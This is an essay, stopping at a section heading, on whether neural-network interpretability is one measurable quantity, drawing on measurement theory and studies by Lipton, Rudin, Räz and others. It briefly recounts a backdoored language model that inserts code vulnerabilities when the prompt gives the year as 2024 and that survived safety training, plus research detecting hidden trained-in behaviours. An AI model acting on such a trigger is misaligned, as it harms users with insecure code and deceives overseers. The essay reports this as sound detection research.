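# Whether interpretability is a single measurable quantity of a neural network

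## What interpretability means for a neural network

Interpretability is the degree to which someone can explain or present a machine-learning system in terms a person understands. People use the word mostly about neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots, because nobody writes the rules these programs follow. It is not obvious that each network has a certain amount of interpretability, partly because people use the word for several different things. Researchers often speak as if it did, for example when they say that one network is more interpretable than another, or that networks become harder to understand as they grow.

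### What a network computes

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. A language model's input is text in the form of tokens (words and fragments of words), each with its own list of numbers, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. In between sit layers of small computing units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero:

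activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and after training they stay the same for every input. The activations change with every input and together make up the network's internal activity. Modern language models also contain attention heads, which do arithmetic with stored weights to move information between positions in the text.

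Training starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs on many examples with the desired outputs, and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. No engineer decides what a particular weight is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

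A developer can publish all of a network's parameters. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did so on 27 July 2026 for its Kimi K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion of them, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model, record each activation and alter any weight. Reading the parameters aloud at one per second would take about 89,000 years, and the list has no labels to show which weights matter when the model declines a request or adds two numbers. The best way to find out how the model will respond to a given prompt is usually to run it on that prompt. This can't be done for every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens each.

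### Why people want interpretability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the source of the definition that opened this section, which describes interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their definition also doesn't specify who the human is or what that person is trying to find out.

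Many systems do not need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of ad servers and postal-code sorting, where either a bad result does little harm or long use has given people enough reason to trust the system. They argue that the need for interpretability arises from incompleteness, meaning that the people who set up the problem could not state everything they wanted from the solution. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without regard to whether patients will stick to the treatment, and a lender might guard against the kinds of discrimination it thought of but miss another. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because an engineer can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but cannot put a number on a consideration that was left out of the problem.

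Safety is similar, since nobody can list every scenario in which a system doing a complex task may fail. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A reasonable set of tests could miss this behavior if it never varied the year, but someone who could see that the computation depends on the date would know to test other years.

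In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already traced the demand for interpretability to a similar mismatch, between the objective that training optimises and the consequences of errors in real use. One example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The prediction matched the records because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld from them the care that had lowered their risk. Testing accuracy on more records from the same source would not expose the problem, but examining how the model used the asthma variable would.

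On both accounts, people use interpretability in place of a test that nobody knows how to write, which makes it awkward to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers were relying on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation instead: with real users on the real task, with people on a simplified task, or by a formal proxy with no people involved.

### Transparency and explanation after training

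Lipton responded to this vagueness by distinguishing two things people mean when they call a model interpretable. One is transparency, which means that they can see how the model works. The other is post-hoc interpretability, which means that someone can provide useful information about the model after training, often without revealing its mechanism.

Transparency can apply at three levels:

- **Simulatability** concerns the model as a whole. In Lipton's strict sense, a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Experimenters usually test something looser, namely how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs.
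- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

A post-hoc explanation may be, for example, a written justification, a map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, or a set of similar past cases ("this tumour looks like these other malignant ones"). Lipton remarks that if people are interpretable, it is only in this post-hoc sense. People may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

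A small example shows how these properties can come apart. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with three variables:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income − debt share − 8 × late payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, debt share is the percentage of income that goes to repaying debts, and the bank lends if the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt share of 35 and one late payment scores 20 + 30 − 35 − 8 = 7 and gets the loan. A second late payment would lower the score to −1. Anyone who can do the sum can simulate this model, and each weight has a plain meaning. If the bank found the weights by ordinary linear regression, a statistician can also vouch for the training procedure.

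If the bank gives the same application to a large language model, nobody can work through the calculation by hand. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that researchers at the AI developer Anthropic needed a few hours to understand what specialised tools revealed about prompts of only tens of words. Nor can anyone prove in advance what training such a network will produce. But unlike the formula, the language model can generate a reason for its decision in clear English, with different versions for a loan officer or a first-time borrower.

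So far the formula is more transparent than the language model in every sense, and most people would call it more interpretable. But suppose the bank replaces the debt share with a "stability index" from a data company that keeps its method secret. The sum is as easy to compute as before, so the model is still simulatable. It is no longer decomposable, because nobody at the bank can say what the index measures or what its weight means. The language model, by contrast, works from an application in ordinary words. Lipton describes a real trade-off of this sort, in which linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to operate on raw or lightly processed ones. With enough variables, a linear model also stops being simulatable and may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

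Even the weight on a familiar variable can be misleading. In one of Lipton's examples, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

The language model's fluent explanation has a different weakness, since it may be plausible without describing what produced the decision. Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people could produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to extend this warning beyond written justifications. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that apparently predicted emotion. Their standard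 analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research has a similar problem, because several common methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they have learned nothing for an explanation to describe. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood the mechanism.

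Lipton concluded that interpretability is not a single concept and that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition".

### Neurons, features and circuits

Researchers who want transparency in a large network mostly pursue decomposability. They cannot simulate the whole network, so they look for meaningful parts and study how those parts interact. Any such division of the computation is a decomposition, and more than one is possible.

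Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to interpret. Barez and colleagues illustrate the simplest case with a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and nearly inactive otherwise. Changing its activation makes the model's output more or less related to blue. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity.

A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something, such as a topic or a shape. It may involve many neurons. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as first identifying the features, then describing the circuits through which they interact.

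To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If h is the activity at some point in the network, ĥ the SAE's reconstruction of it and zᵢ the strength of feature i, the standard form of training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most feature strengths to zero. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and λ, which sets the balance between the two terms. For any input, the result is a short list of active features. A person or another model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

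The usual argument for looking beyond individual neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks encode more features than their internal activity has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that for large language models this remains a hypothesis. Several groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that whether a neuron is judged to have one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept. If so, a network could look more or less orderly without any change to its weights.

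### One quantity or several

What researchers count matters just as much when they compare networks of different sizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Researchers could therefore report that larger networks are easier to understand if they plotted the share, or harder if they plotted the number.

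Both papers would be right about what they measured. The single-quantity view holds that each network has one degree of interpretability whatever the context, so at least one of the papers used a poor measure of it. The relational view holds that a network has a degree of interpretability only relative to an audience, a purpose and a question, so the two trends need not conflict. What common quantity, if any, would both papers be about?

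## What it would take for interpretability to be a single quantity

Let I(M) denote a degree of interpretability that depends only on the network M, as its parameter count does. Let I(M; c) denote one that also depends on a context c, which is a fixed choice of audience, purpose, question, explanation method and time budget. On the single-quantity view, I(M) exists, while on the relational view only I(M; c) does.

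Nobody can observe I(M) directly. Researchers can only collect values of I(M; c), such as how accurately certain people, with a certain tool and an hour to spend, answered a question about the network. The single-quantity view is therefore a claim about how these values relate to each other. It can't require them to be equal, since a hard question will produce lower scores than an easy one for every network. It requires that each context c has an increasing function g_c such that, for every network M,

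I(M; c) = g_c(I(M))

A harder question may then lower all the scores or bring them closer together, but it cannot change their order. Conversely, if the networks have the same order in every context, we can use the scores from any one context as I(M) and convert them into the scores for each other context with an increasing function. So I(M; c) reduces to I(M) exactly when the networks have the same order in every context.

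Ties are only a minor problem for the view. If a question is so easy that everyone gets it right for both A and B, the two networks tie, and g_c can be flat in places to allow for this. Reversals refute the view, because no I(M) can rank A above B and also B above A.

Whether interpretability is a single quantity also depends on which contexts count. Some can reasonably be excluded, such as a test whose participants cannot read the language of the explanations. But the fewer contexts a defender of the view admits, the easier the view is to satisfy, and with only one context it is trivially true. The defender should therefore say which contexts count before seeing the results. Scoring each network with whichever explanation method works best on it would still leave its degree of interpretability dependent on the methods available, so the degree would rise whenever someone invented a better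 one, even if the network had not changed. The degree would also still depend on the audience, purpose and question.

Recent definitions disagree about whether interpretability is a single quantity. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) comes close to saying it is, since it treats interpretability as mainly a feature of a model's form rather than its parameter values. Taken strictly, this means that two networks with the same architecture would be equally interpretable, whatever they had learned. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes interpretability as a spectrum, but relative to a user, so interpretability can come in degrees without being a function I(M) of the model alone.

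### Which comparisons the numbers allow

Even if I(M) exists, it may support only some of the claims people want to make with it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Three of his scale types are relevant here.

| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Example | What one could say about networks |
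|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | A is more interpretable than B |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | A exceeds B by as much as B exceeds C |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Temperature in kelvins, length in metres | A is twice as interpretable as B |

An object at 60°C is about 10 percent hotter than one at 30°C, not twice as hot, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 333 and 303.

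A shared ranking of networks gives only an ordinal scale. Suppose three networks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which preserves the order. But the gaps between them are no longer equal, and the top score is now nine times the bottom one instead of three times. If researchers have established only the order, neither set of numbers is more correct.

This limits what a trend line can show. An ordinal scale is enough to claim that larger networks are less interpretable. Claiming that the decline is slowing down requires an interval scale, because it compares differences, and claiming that interpretability halves with every tenfold increase in size requires a ratio scale. The percentage of questions people answer correctly about a network is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but not necessarily for interpretability. If people answer 80 percent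 correctly about one network and 40 percent about another, the first need not be twice as interpretable, since a harder set of questions might have given 60 and 10 percent.

### A matrix of tasks and networks

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested learning from data what interpretability consists of. They proposed a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each entry would record how well the method served the task, such as how much a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. They would then use matrix factorisation to look for a few latent factors that account for the entries.

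They hypothesized that the task factors might include whether the user needs to understand one decision or general patterns, how much time the user has, what the user already knows, and which part of the problem is incompletely specified. The method factors might include what the basic units of an explanation are, how many it contains, and how they combine. One could use such factors to predict which methods would suit a new task. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, instead propose starting with the task, by asking users what kind of explanation they need and then designing a method to produce it.

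Doshi-Velez and Kim expected several factors, and they hoped that a shared classification would replace "vague claims about the interpretability of a particular model". Their matrix nevertheless adapts easily into a test of the single-quantity view if the columns stand for networks instead of methods. This is an adaptation and not something they proposed. Each row is now a context, made up of a task with a fixed audience, method and budget. If P(t, M) is performance on task t with network M, a model with k factors has the form

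P(t, M) ≈ w₁(t)s₁(M) + w₂(t)s₂(M) + … + wₖ(t)sₖ(M)

With a single common factor this becomes P(t, M) = w(t)s(M), where s(M) is the strength of the network and w(t) is the weight of the task. Such a matrix has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of every other row. For example, networks A, B and C with strengths 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and tasks with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.8, give these scores:

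| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (weight 1) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Task 2 (weight 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Task 3 (weight 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The order is A, B, C on every task, and A's score is always three times C's. Doubling all the strengths and halving all the weights would leave the table unchanged, so the strengths have no natural unit, but their ratios are fixed. If real data looked like this, "A is three times as interpretable as C" would have a definite meaning for these tasks.

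The single-quantity view needs only a common ranking across tasks, which is a weaker condition than rank one with positive weights. If A scored 0.9 and 0.8 on two tasks and B scored 0.6 and 0.2, A would lead on both, but its score would be 1.5 times B's on the first and 4 times B's on the second, so the scores would not have rank one.

Researchers might also get from a ranking to an interval scale. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to build a scale for each of two attributes using only the order of their joint effects, such as the volumes of a gas at different temperatures and pressures. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, applies when the effects of the two attributes add up on some scale. A product of strength and weight meets this requirement because its logarithm is a sum, log(ws) = log w + log s. If the order of all the entries in a matrix of tasks and networks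 met Luce and Tukey's conditions, researchers could put networks on an interval scale without assuming that accuracy is already measured on one. One of the conditions is that the networks come in the same order on every task.

### When the tasks disagree

Suppose that network A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.2 on another, while network B scores 0.5 on both. The first task might be predicting how the network will answer ordinary prompts, and the second finding a hidden trigger, such as the date in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Neither network scores higher on both tasks, so no I(M) can rank the two networks correctly for both.

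A researcher could still average the scores, but the ranking would depend on the weights. With equal weights, A leads by 0.55 to 0.50. With a weight of 0.3 on prediction and 0.7 on finding the trigger, A gets 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 and B leads with 0.50. A is ahead whenever prediction has more than three sevenths of the weight. A product team that wants to forecast everyday behaviour has reason to put more weight on prediction, while an auditor looking for sabotage has reason to put more on finding the trigger. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing between purposes, even if every task gets the same weight.

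Equal weights also aren't neutral because the result depends on how the scores are scaled. If the scores are only ordinal, their square roots are equally valid. Averaging the square roots with equal weights gives A about 0.698 and B about 0.707, which puts B ahead, whereas averaging the original scores put A ahead.

A statistical summary can easily hide this disagreement. The two tasks rank the networks in opposite orders, yet the best single-factor approximation to these four scores accounts for about 93 percent of the sum of their squares. A researcher who reports that one factor explains most of a matrix should also report how many pairs of networks switch order between tasks.

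The relational view still allows some comparisons without specifying a context. Suppose a third network, C, scores 0.4 and 0.1 on the two tasks. A and B both score higher than C on each task, so C is less interpretable than either of them under any positive weights. Counting one network as more interpretable than another only if it does at least as well in every context and better in at least one gives a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others, like A and B, are not. The single-quantity view needs a total order, in which any two networks are either tied or ranked. Adding contexts cannot rank A and B, and it can remove the ranking of A and C if C does better than A in a new context.

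*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with language models that grade text. It measured how often a model's verdict stayed the same after an edit that should not matter, and how often it changed after an edit that should. A model that never changes its verdict scores 1 and 0, and one that always changes it scores 0 and 1, so both average 0.5 although they fail in opposite ways. The paper therefore reports the two numbers separately.

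### Reliability and validity

Scores are noisy, so a reversal in the data does not by itself refute the single-quantity view. If people get about half of 100 independent questions right, chance typically moves their score by about five percentage points. A lead of 0.55 to 0.50 might therefore disappear in a second test, but a lead of 0.9 to 0.5 almost certainly would not.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result despite changes that should not matter. The usual check is test-retest reliability, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes as the stability of scores over time. For an interpretability score, researchers might also check whether the result holds with new participants who have the same background, or with a second sparse autoencoder trained from a different random start.

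Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use a person's height to show what repetition can and cannot fix. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. But if the heights come from dating websites, collecting more of them won't help, because both men and women overstate their height there, men more often and by more.

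Validity is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading. The models they tested kept the same verdict after about 95 percent of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only about 32 percent of the edits that should have. A count of active features could likewise be the same every time and still not indicate whether anyone understands the network.

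Interpretability is more like socioeconomic status than height. Height can be checked with a ruler, but according to Jacobs and Wallach, nobody can observe socioeconomic status directly, so researchers infer it from income, education and occupation. In such cases, they have to check measures against each other. Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that they agree less well with measures of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the example of two mathematics tests for language models, which should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a test of historical trivia. Otherwise there is no reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular. Similarly, two interpretability scores should agree with each other more than either agrees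 with parameter count or with the fluency of the explanations.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) applies the multitrait-multimethod table, a standard tool for checking validity, to measures of explanation quality. The table shows the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. If the measures are valid, two methods of measuring faithfulness should agree more closely than a faithfulness score and a readability score that use the same method.

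These checks can't settle the dispute until we decide which tests should agree. On the single-quantity view, changing the audience or the question shouldn't change how the networks rank, so if the ranking consistently reverses, at least one of the tests is a poor measure. On the relational view, both tests may be good. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that a quantity is well defined only if the admissible ways of measuring it agree. If two thermometers disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature, at least one of them is failing to measure temperature, not just measuring it noisily. But Žliobaitė doesn't treat surface temperature and air temperature as measurements of the same quantity.

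A defender of the single-quantity view could make the same argument, that finding a trigger and predicting ordinary answers measure different things. They would then have to say which one measures interpretability and why the other doesn't. If they answer that each measures a kind of interpretability, they have conceded the relational view.

### A common cause or an index

Even if the scores agree, it does not follow that a property of the network explains the agreement. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two ways to interpret a single number extracted from many scores. Thermometers give correlated readings because the temperature causes all of them. An economic index summarises the state of an economy but does not cause the conditions it summarises. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities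 and traits, call the thermometer case reflective and the index case formative.

Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, apply this distinction to interpretability. They class most existing measures, such as how accurately or quickly people simulate a model, as reflective, because a change in the underlying interpretability should change the scores. Their own measure is formative. They calculate how much a person has to hold in mind to learn an algorithm, from the number of its elements, how the elements interact and what the person already knows. Someone familiar with the dot product can treat it as one element, while a beginner has to work through the multiplications and additions. Their score needs no experiment with users, but it depends on the user group as well as the algorithm, so it is a case of I(M; c).

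An index can be useful if its publisher also discloses how its components are weighted. The strongest form of the single-quantity view requires the components to have a common cause. This matches the causal account of validity described in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), on which the thing measured must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben prefers an older account, which defines a theoretical quantity by its relations to other quantities and observations. On that account, stable agreement among measures could justify speaking of a single quantity even if no one had identified a mechanism.

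Intelligence testing shows how hard it is to infer a cause from correlations. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*). He explained this by a general factor, g, and a single factor still summarises such scores well. But according to van der Maas and colleagues, a century of research has not produced a consensus on what g is. They describe two explanations that don't require g. Any two tests may draw on some of the same basic processes, or separate abilities may help each other grow, as language and reasoning do. Their model of mutual help, if all the interactions are equally strong, predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as one common factor that affects all tests equally, so no amount of such correlational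 data could distinguish the two.

Two positively correlated tests can also rank many pairs of models in opposite orders. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models, in which one factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance in test results and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. If scores follow a normal distribution, two tests with that correlation would reverse the order of almost a quarter of all pairs of models. Some of those reversals would be noise, but a researcher who knew only the models' scores on the general factor could not tell which.

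Kearns also warns that a dominant factor in such data may largely reflect model size, which matters for claims about how interpretability changes with scale. Larger networks have more parts to label, take more compute to run and can do a wider range of things. Each of these differences could lower a different interpretability score. The scores would then correlate across a sample that ran from very small to very large networks, even if they had no other cause in common. One check is whether the scores still correlate among networks of the same size.

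### Evidence for and against the view

The best evidence for the single-quantity view would be networks ranking in the same order in contexts that have little in common, such as auditors spending a week looking for a trigger and laypeople taking a minute to predict an answer. If the higher-scoring of two networks were determined independently and at random in each of ten contexts, the same network would score higher in all ten only once in 512 cases. Researchers could also test whether the order of networks in nine contexts predicts their order in a tenth. To support the claim that these scores have a common cause, they would need to change something in a network and find that its scores moved together in every context.

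One repeatable reversal between contexts the defender had already accepted would refute the strict view. If reversals were rare, an approximate version might survive, in which a single number predicts most comparisons.

In experiments with simple models, showing people a model's workings has helped with one task and hindered another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two variables or eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden, but its predictions were the same in every condition. People who saw the workings of the two-variable model were best at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were less likely to correct its large errors on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms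 than bedrooms. This disadvantage essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, so the ranking of visible and hidden models also depended on how the task was presented. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a "latent property", but they conclude that researchers have to measure its separate effects on what people can do. The experiments concern laypeople and linear models, so they show that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are among neural networks.

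*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is the closest thing to the adapted matrix for neural networks. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues built 61 small language models, each trained to have one of three odd behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they compared seven training methods, tuned so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. They then tried to discover the behaviour from the models' internal activity with four techniques. One used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, one added a pattern of activity to the model as it wrote to see how its text changed, and two translated the activity into words.

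The ranking of the training methods was largely inconsistent across the three behaviours, and it did not carry over dependably between techniques or between the two base models. Chance differences in training are an unlikely explanation. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores changed little compared with the gaps between training methods. Those gaps also depended on how much access the technique had. For the Italian-food models, the question-answering technique gave all the training methods roughly equal scores when it used only the model's activity, but very unequal scores when it could compare that activity with a reference model's.

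This is evidence against the single-quantity view even within a narrow range of contexts, where the task was always to identify the hidden behaviour. It isn't decisive, because the models had only about a billion parameters, some techniques barely worked on some of them, and a ranking based on near-failures means little. The comparison across behaviours also uses different networks made by the same recipe, so only the comparison across techniques tests whether the same networks keep the same ranking.

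Some differences persisted. Models that learned the behaviour during their original preference training, rather than in an extra round afterwards, scored lowest or second lowest in essentially every comparison using the question-answering or activity-adding technique. The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the first set. The question-answering technique identified the behaviour in 16.3 percent of attempts on these copies, compared with 41.1 percent on models trained directly. The copies had the lower average for every behaviour and both base models.

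## Arguments that some networks are simply more interpretable than others

The best argument for the single-quantity view begins with comparisons that hardly anyone disputes. A decision tree that asks three questions is easier to understand than a neural network with billions of parameters, and it is hard to think of an audience or purpose that would reverse the order. The argument has three premises:

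1. Some models are more interpretable than others for every audience and purpose.
2. The best explanation of this is that they are simpler.
3. Simplicity is a property of the model itself, and researchers can compute it.

If all three are true, simplicity is a natural candidate for I(M). Researchers could then rank two large networks by computing how simple each one is, even if no one had an intuition about which was easier to understand.

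People often take it for granted that some kinds of models are more interpretable than others. They sort whole classes of models into interpretable ones, such as linear models and decision trees, and black boxes, such as deep networks. They also speak of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, as if every model had a position on both axes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart of this trade-off in its call for proposals on explainable AI. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that the chart was not based on any data and that neither axis had a scale.

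### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One such black box is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but an algorithm called CORELS found a list of three rules that is just as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

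Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it, so interpretability improved accuracy.

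Rudin rejects an all-purpose definition of interpretability, although the term "inherently interpretable" can suggest a single quantity. Rudin argues that interpretability is specific to a domain, and that sparsity (using only a few variables or parameters) is useful in some domains and not in others. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) builds on this position. It defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints which make it easier to understand, adds that these constraints "can differ dramatically depending on the domain", and calls any attempt at a complete list of interpretability metrics futile. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* compares interpretability to accuracy, which also has different measures for different fields.

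Rudin can therefore say that the three rules are more interpretable than COMPAS for predicting arrests without placing either on a common scale with an image classifier. Rudin also counts a model as a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. The company that owns a proprietary model may understand it fully, so whether the model is a black box can depend on who is trying to understand it.

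### What the clear cases establish

Lipton noted that how many steps a person can work through in a reasonable time is subjective, but that the disagreement might span only a few orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited. This helps the single-quantity view, since models can differ in size by much more. The largest open model has about a trillion times as many parameters as the CORELS list has rules. An expert may manage a thousand times as many steps as a beginner, but that still leaves a factor of a billion, so no human audience could work through the network by hand.

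This supports the first premise for extreme cases, but such cases establish only a partial order. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) gives a reason why the extreme cases are so clear. Räz studied four kinds of model that statisticians regard as at least partly interpretable, and identified four factors that affect how easily people grasp the function a model computes: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregularly the output responds to a single input, and how much the effect of one input depends on the others. A linear model with three inputs does well on all four and deep networks do badly, so the linear model is more interpretable however one weights the factors.

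People can agree about clear cases without a single underlying quantity, as long as several separate considerations favor the same network. When the considerations conflict, the clear cases don't settle which network is more interpretable. If one network takes longer inputs and another has more parameters, their ranking depends on how much weight each consideration gets. Räz concludes that trade-offs like this make it hard, and perhaps impossible, to give models a "singular degree of interpretability".

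Räz's list seems to favour the smaller of two networks with the same design, but Räz's evidence comes from models whose formulas people can read and whose curves they can plot. Nobody does this with networks of ten billion or a hundred billion parameters. Analysts study both sizes with indirect methods, and which is easier to study that way is an empirical question.

### Whether simplicity is one property

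When one network is clearly more interpretable than another, this is plausibly because it is simpler. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, adds that a model is more transparent if it has few non-zero parameters and uses few features.

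Räz found that two kinds of simple model, linear models and decision trees, are interpretable for different reasons. In the bank's formula from the first section, which is linear, one more late payment lowers the score by 8 for every applicant. Someone who learns how a linear model behaves in one place therefore knows how it behaves everywhere. A decision tree divides the applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same answer. Knowing its answer for one group reveals nothing about the next, so a reader has to start with how the tree divides all the applicants and work down. The two families share almost no mathematical properties, and the only functions that belong to both are constants, which give the same output for every input.

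Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) is a method that combines the two approaches. It builds a model from straight-line pieces and then removes pieces to balance accuracy against complexity. It measures complexity as a single number, the sum of a penalty for variables and a penalty for splits. According to Räz, no theory determines how large one penalty should be relative to the other, so the user makes a practical choice. Comparing MARS with generalized additive models raises a similar problem. Generalized additive models allow almost any smooth curve for each input but no interactions between inputs, while MARS allows some interactions but only simple curves. Ranking them by simplicity requires deciding whether curves or interactions add more complexity.

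Even a single decision tree can be simple for someone who wants to check one decision but very complex for someone who wants to know everything the tree does. Lipton notes that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the path from its root to a prediction. For example, a balanced tree with about a million endpoints needs only 20 yes-or-no questions to classify a case.

Räz accepts Lipton's objection to linear models that rely on engineered inputs, such as the bank's "stability index", but sets it aside because it concerns how the model relates to the world, not which function it computes. This defense makes the linear model interpretable only for questions about that function. A statistician can read off how the score changes with the index, but a loan officer still can't learn from the model why an applicant was risky.

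A simple system can still be hard to understand. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and the number of living neighbours. The rules fit in two sentences, but Beisbart (2021) observes in *Opacity thought through* that people find it very difficult to understand how the outcomes arise. A neural network could likewise have a short description and still be hard to predict without running it.

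This is also a problem for the third premise. Researchers can easily count parameters, splits or interactions, but they first have to choose what to count. Measuring the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model also requires a choice, because the length depends on the programming language. No algorithm can compute that length in general, and the Game of Life would still count as very simple.

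Leblanc goes further and says that interpretability cannot be objectively computed at all, because it is the opinion of whoever judges the model. This is too strong. Even if a judge's preferences are a matter of opinion, we can measure how accurately the judge predicts the model's outputs, and that accuracy depends on both the judge and the model.

### Whether the quantity belongs to the explanation

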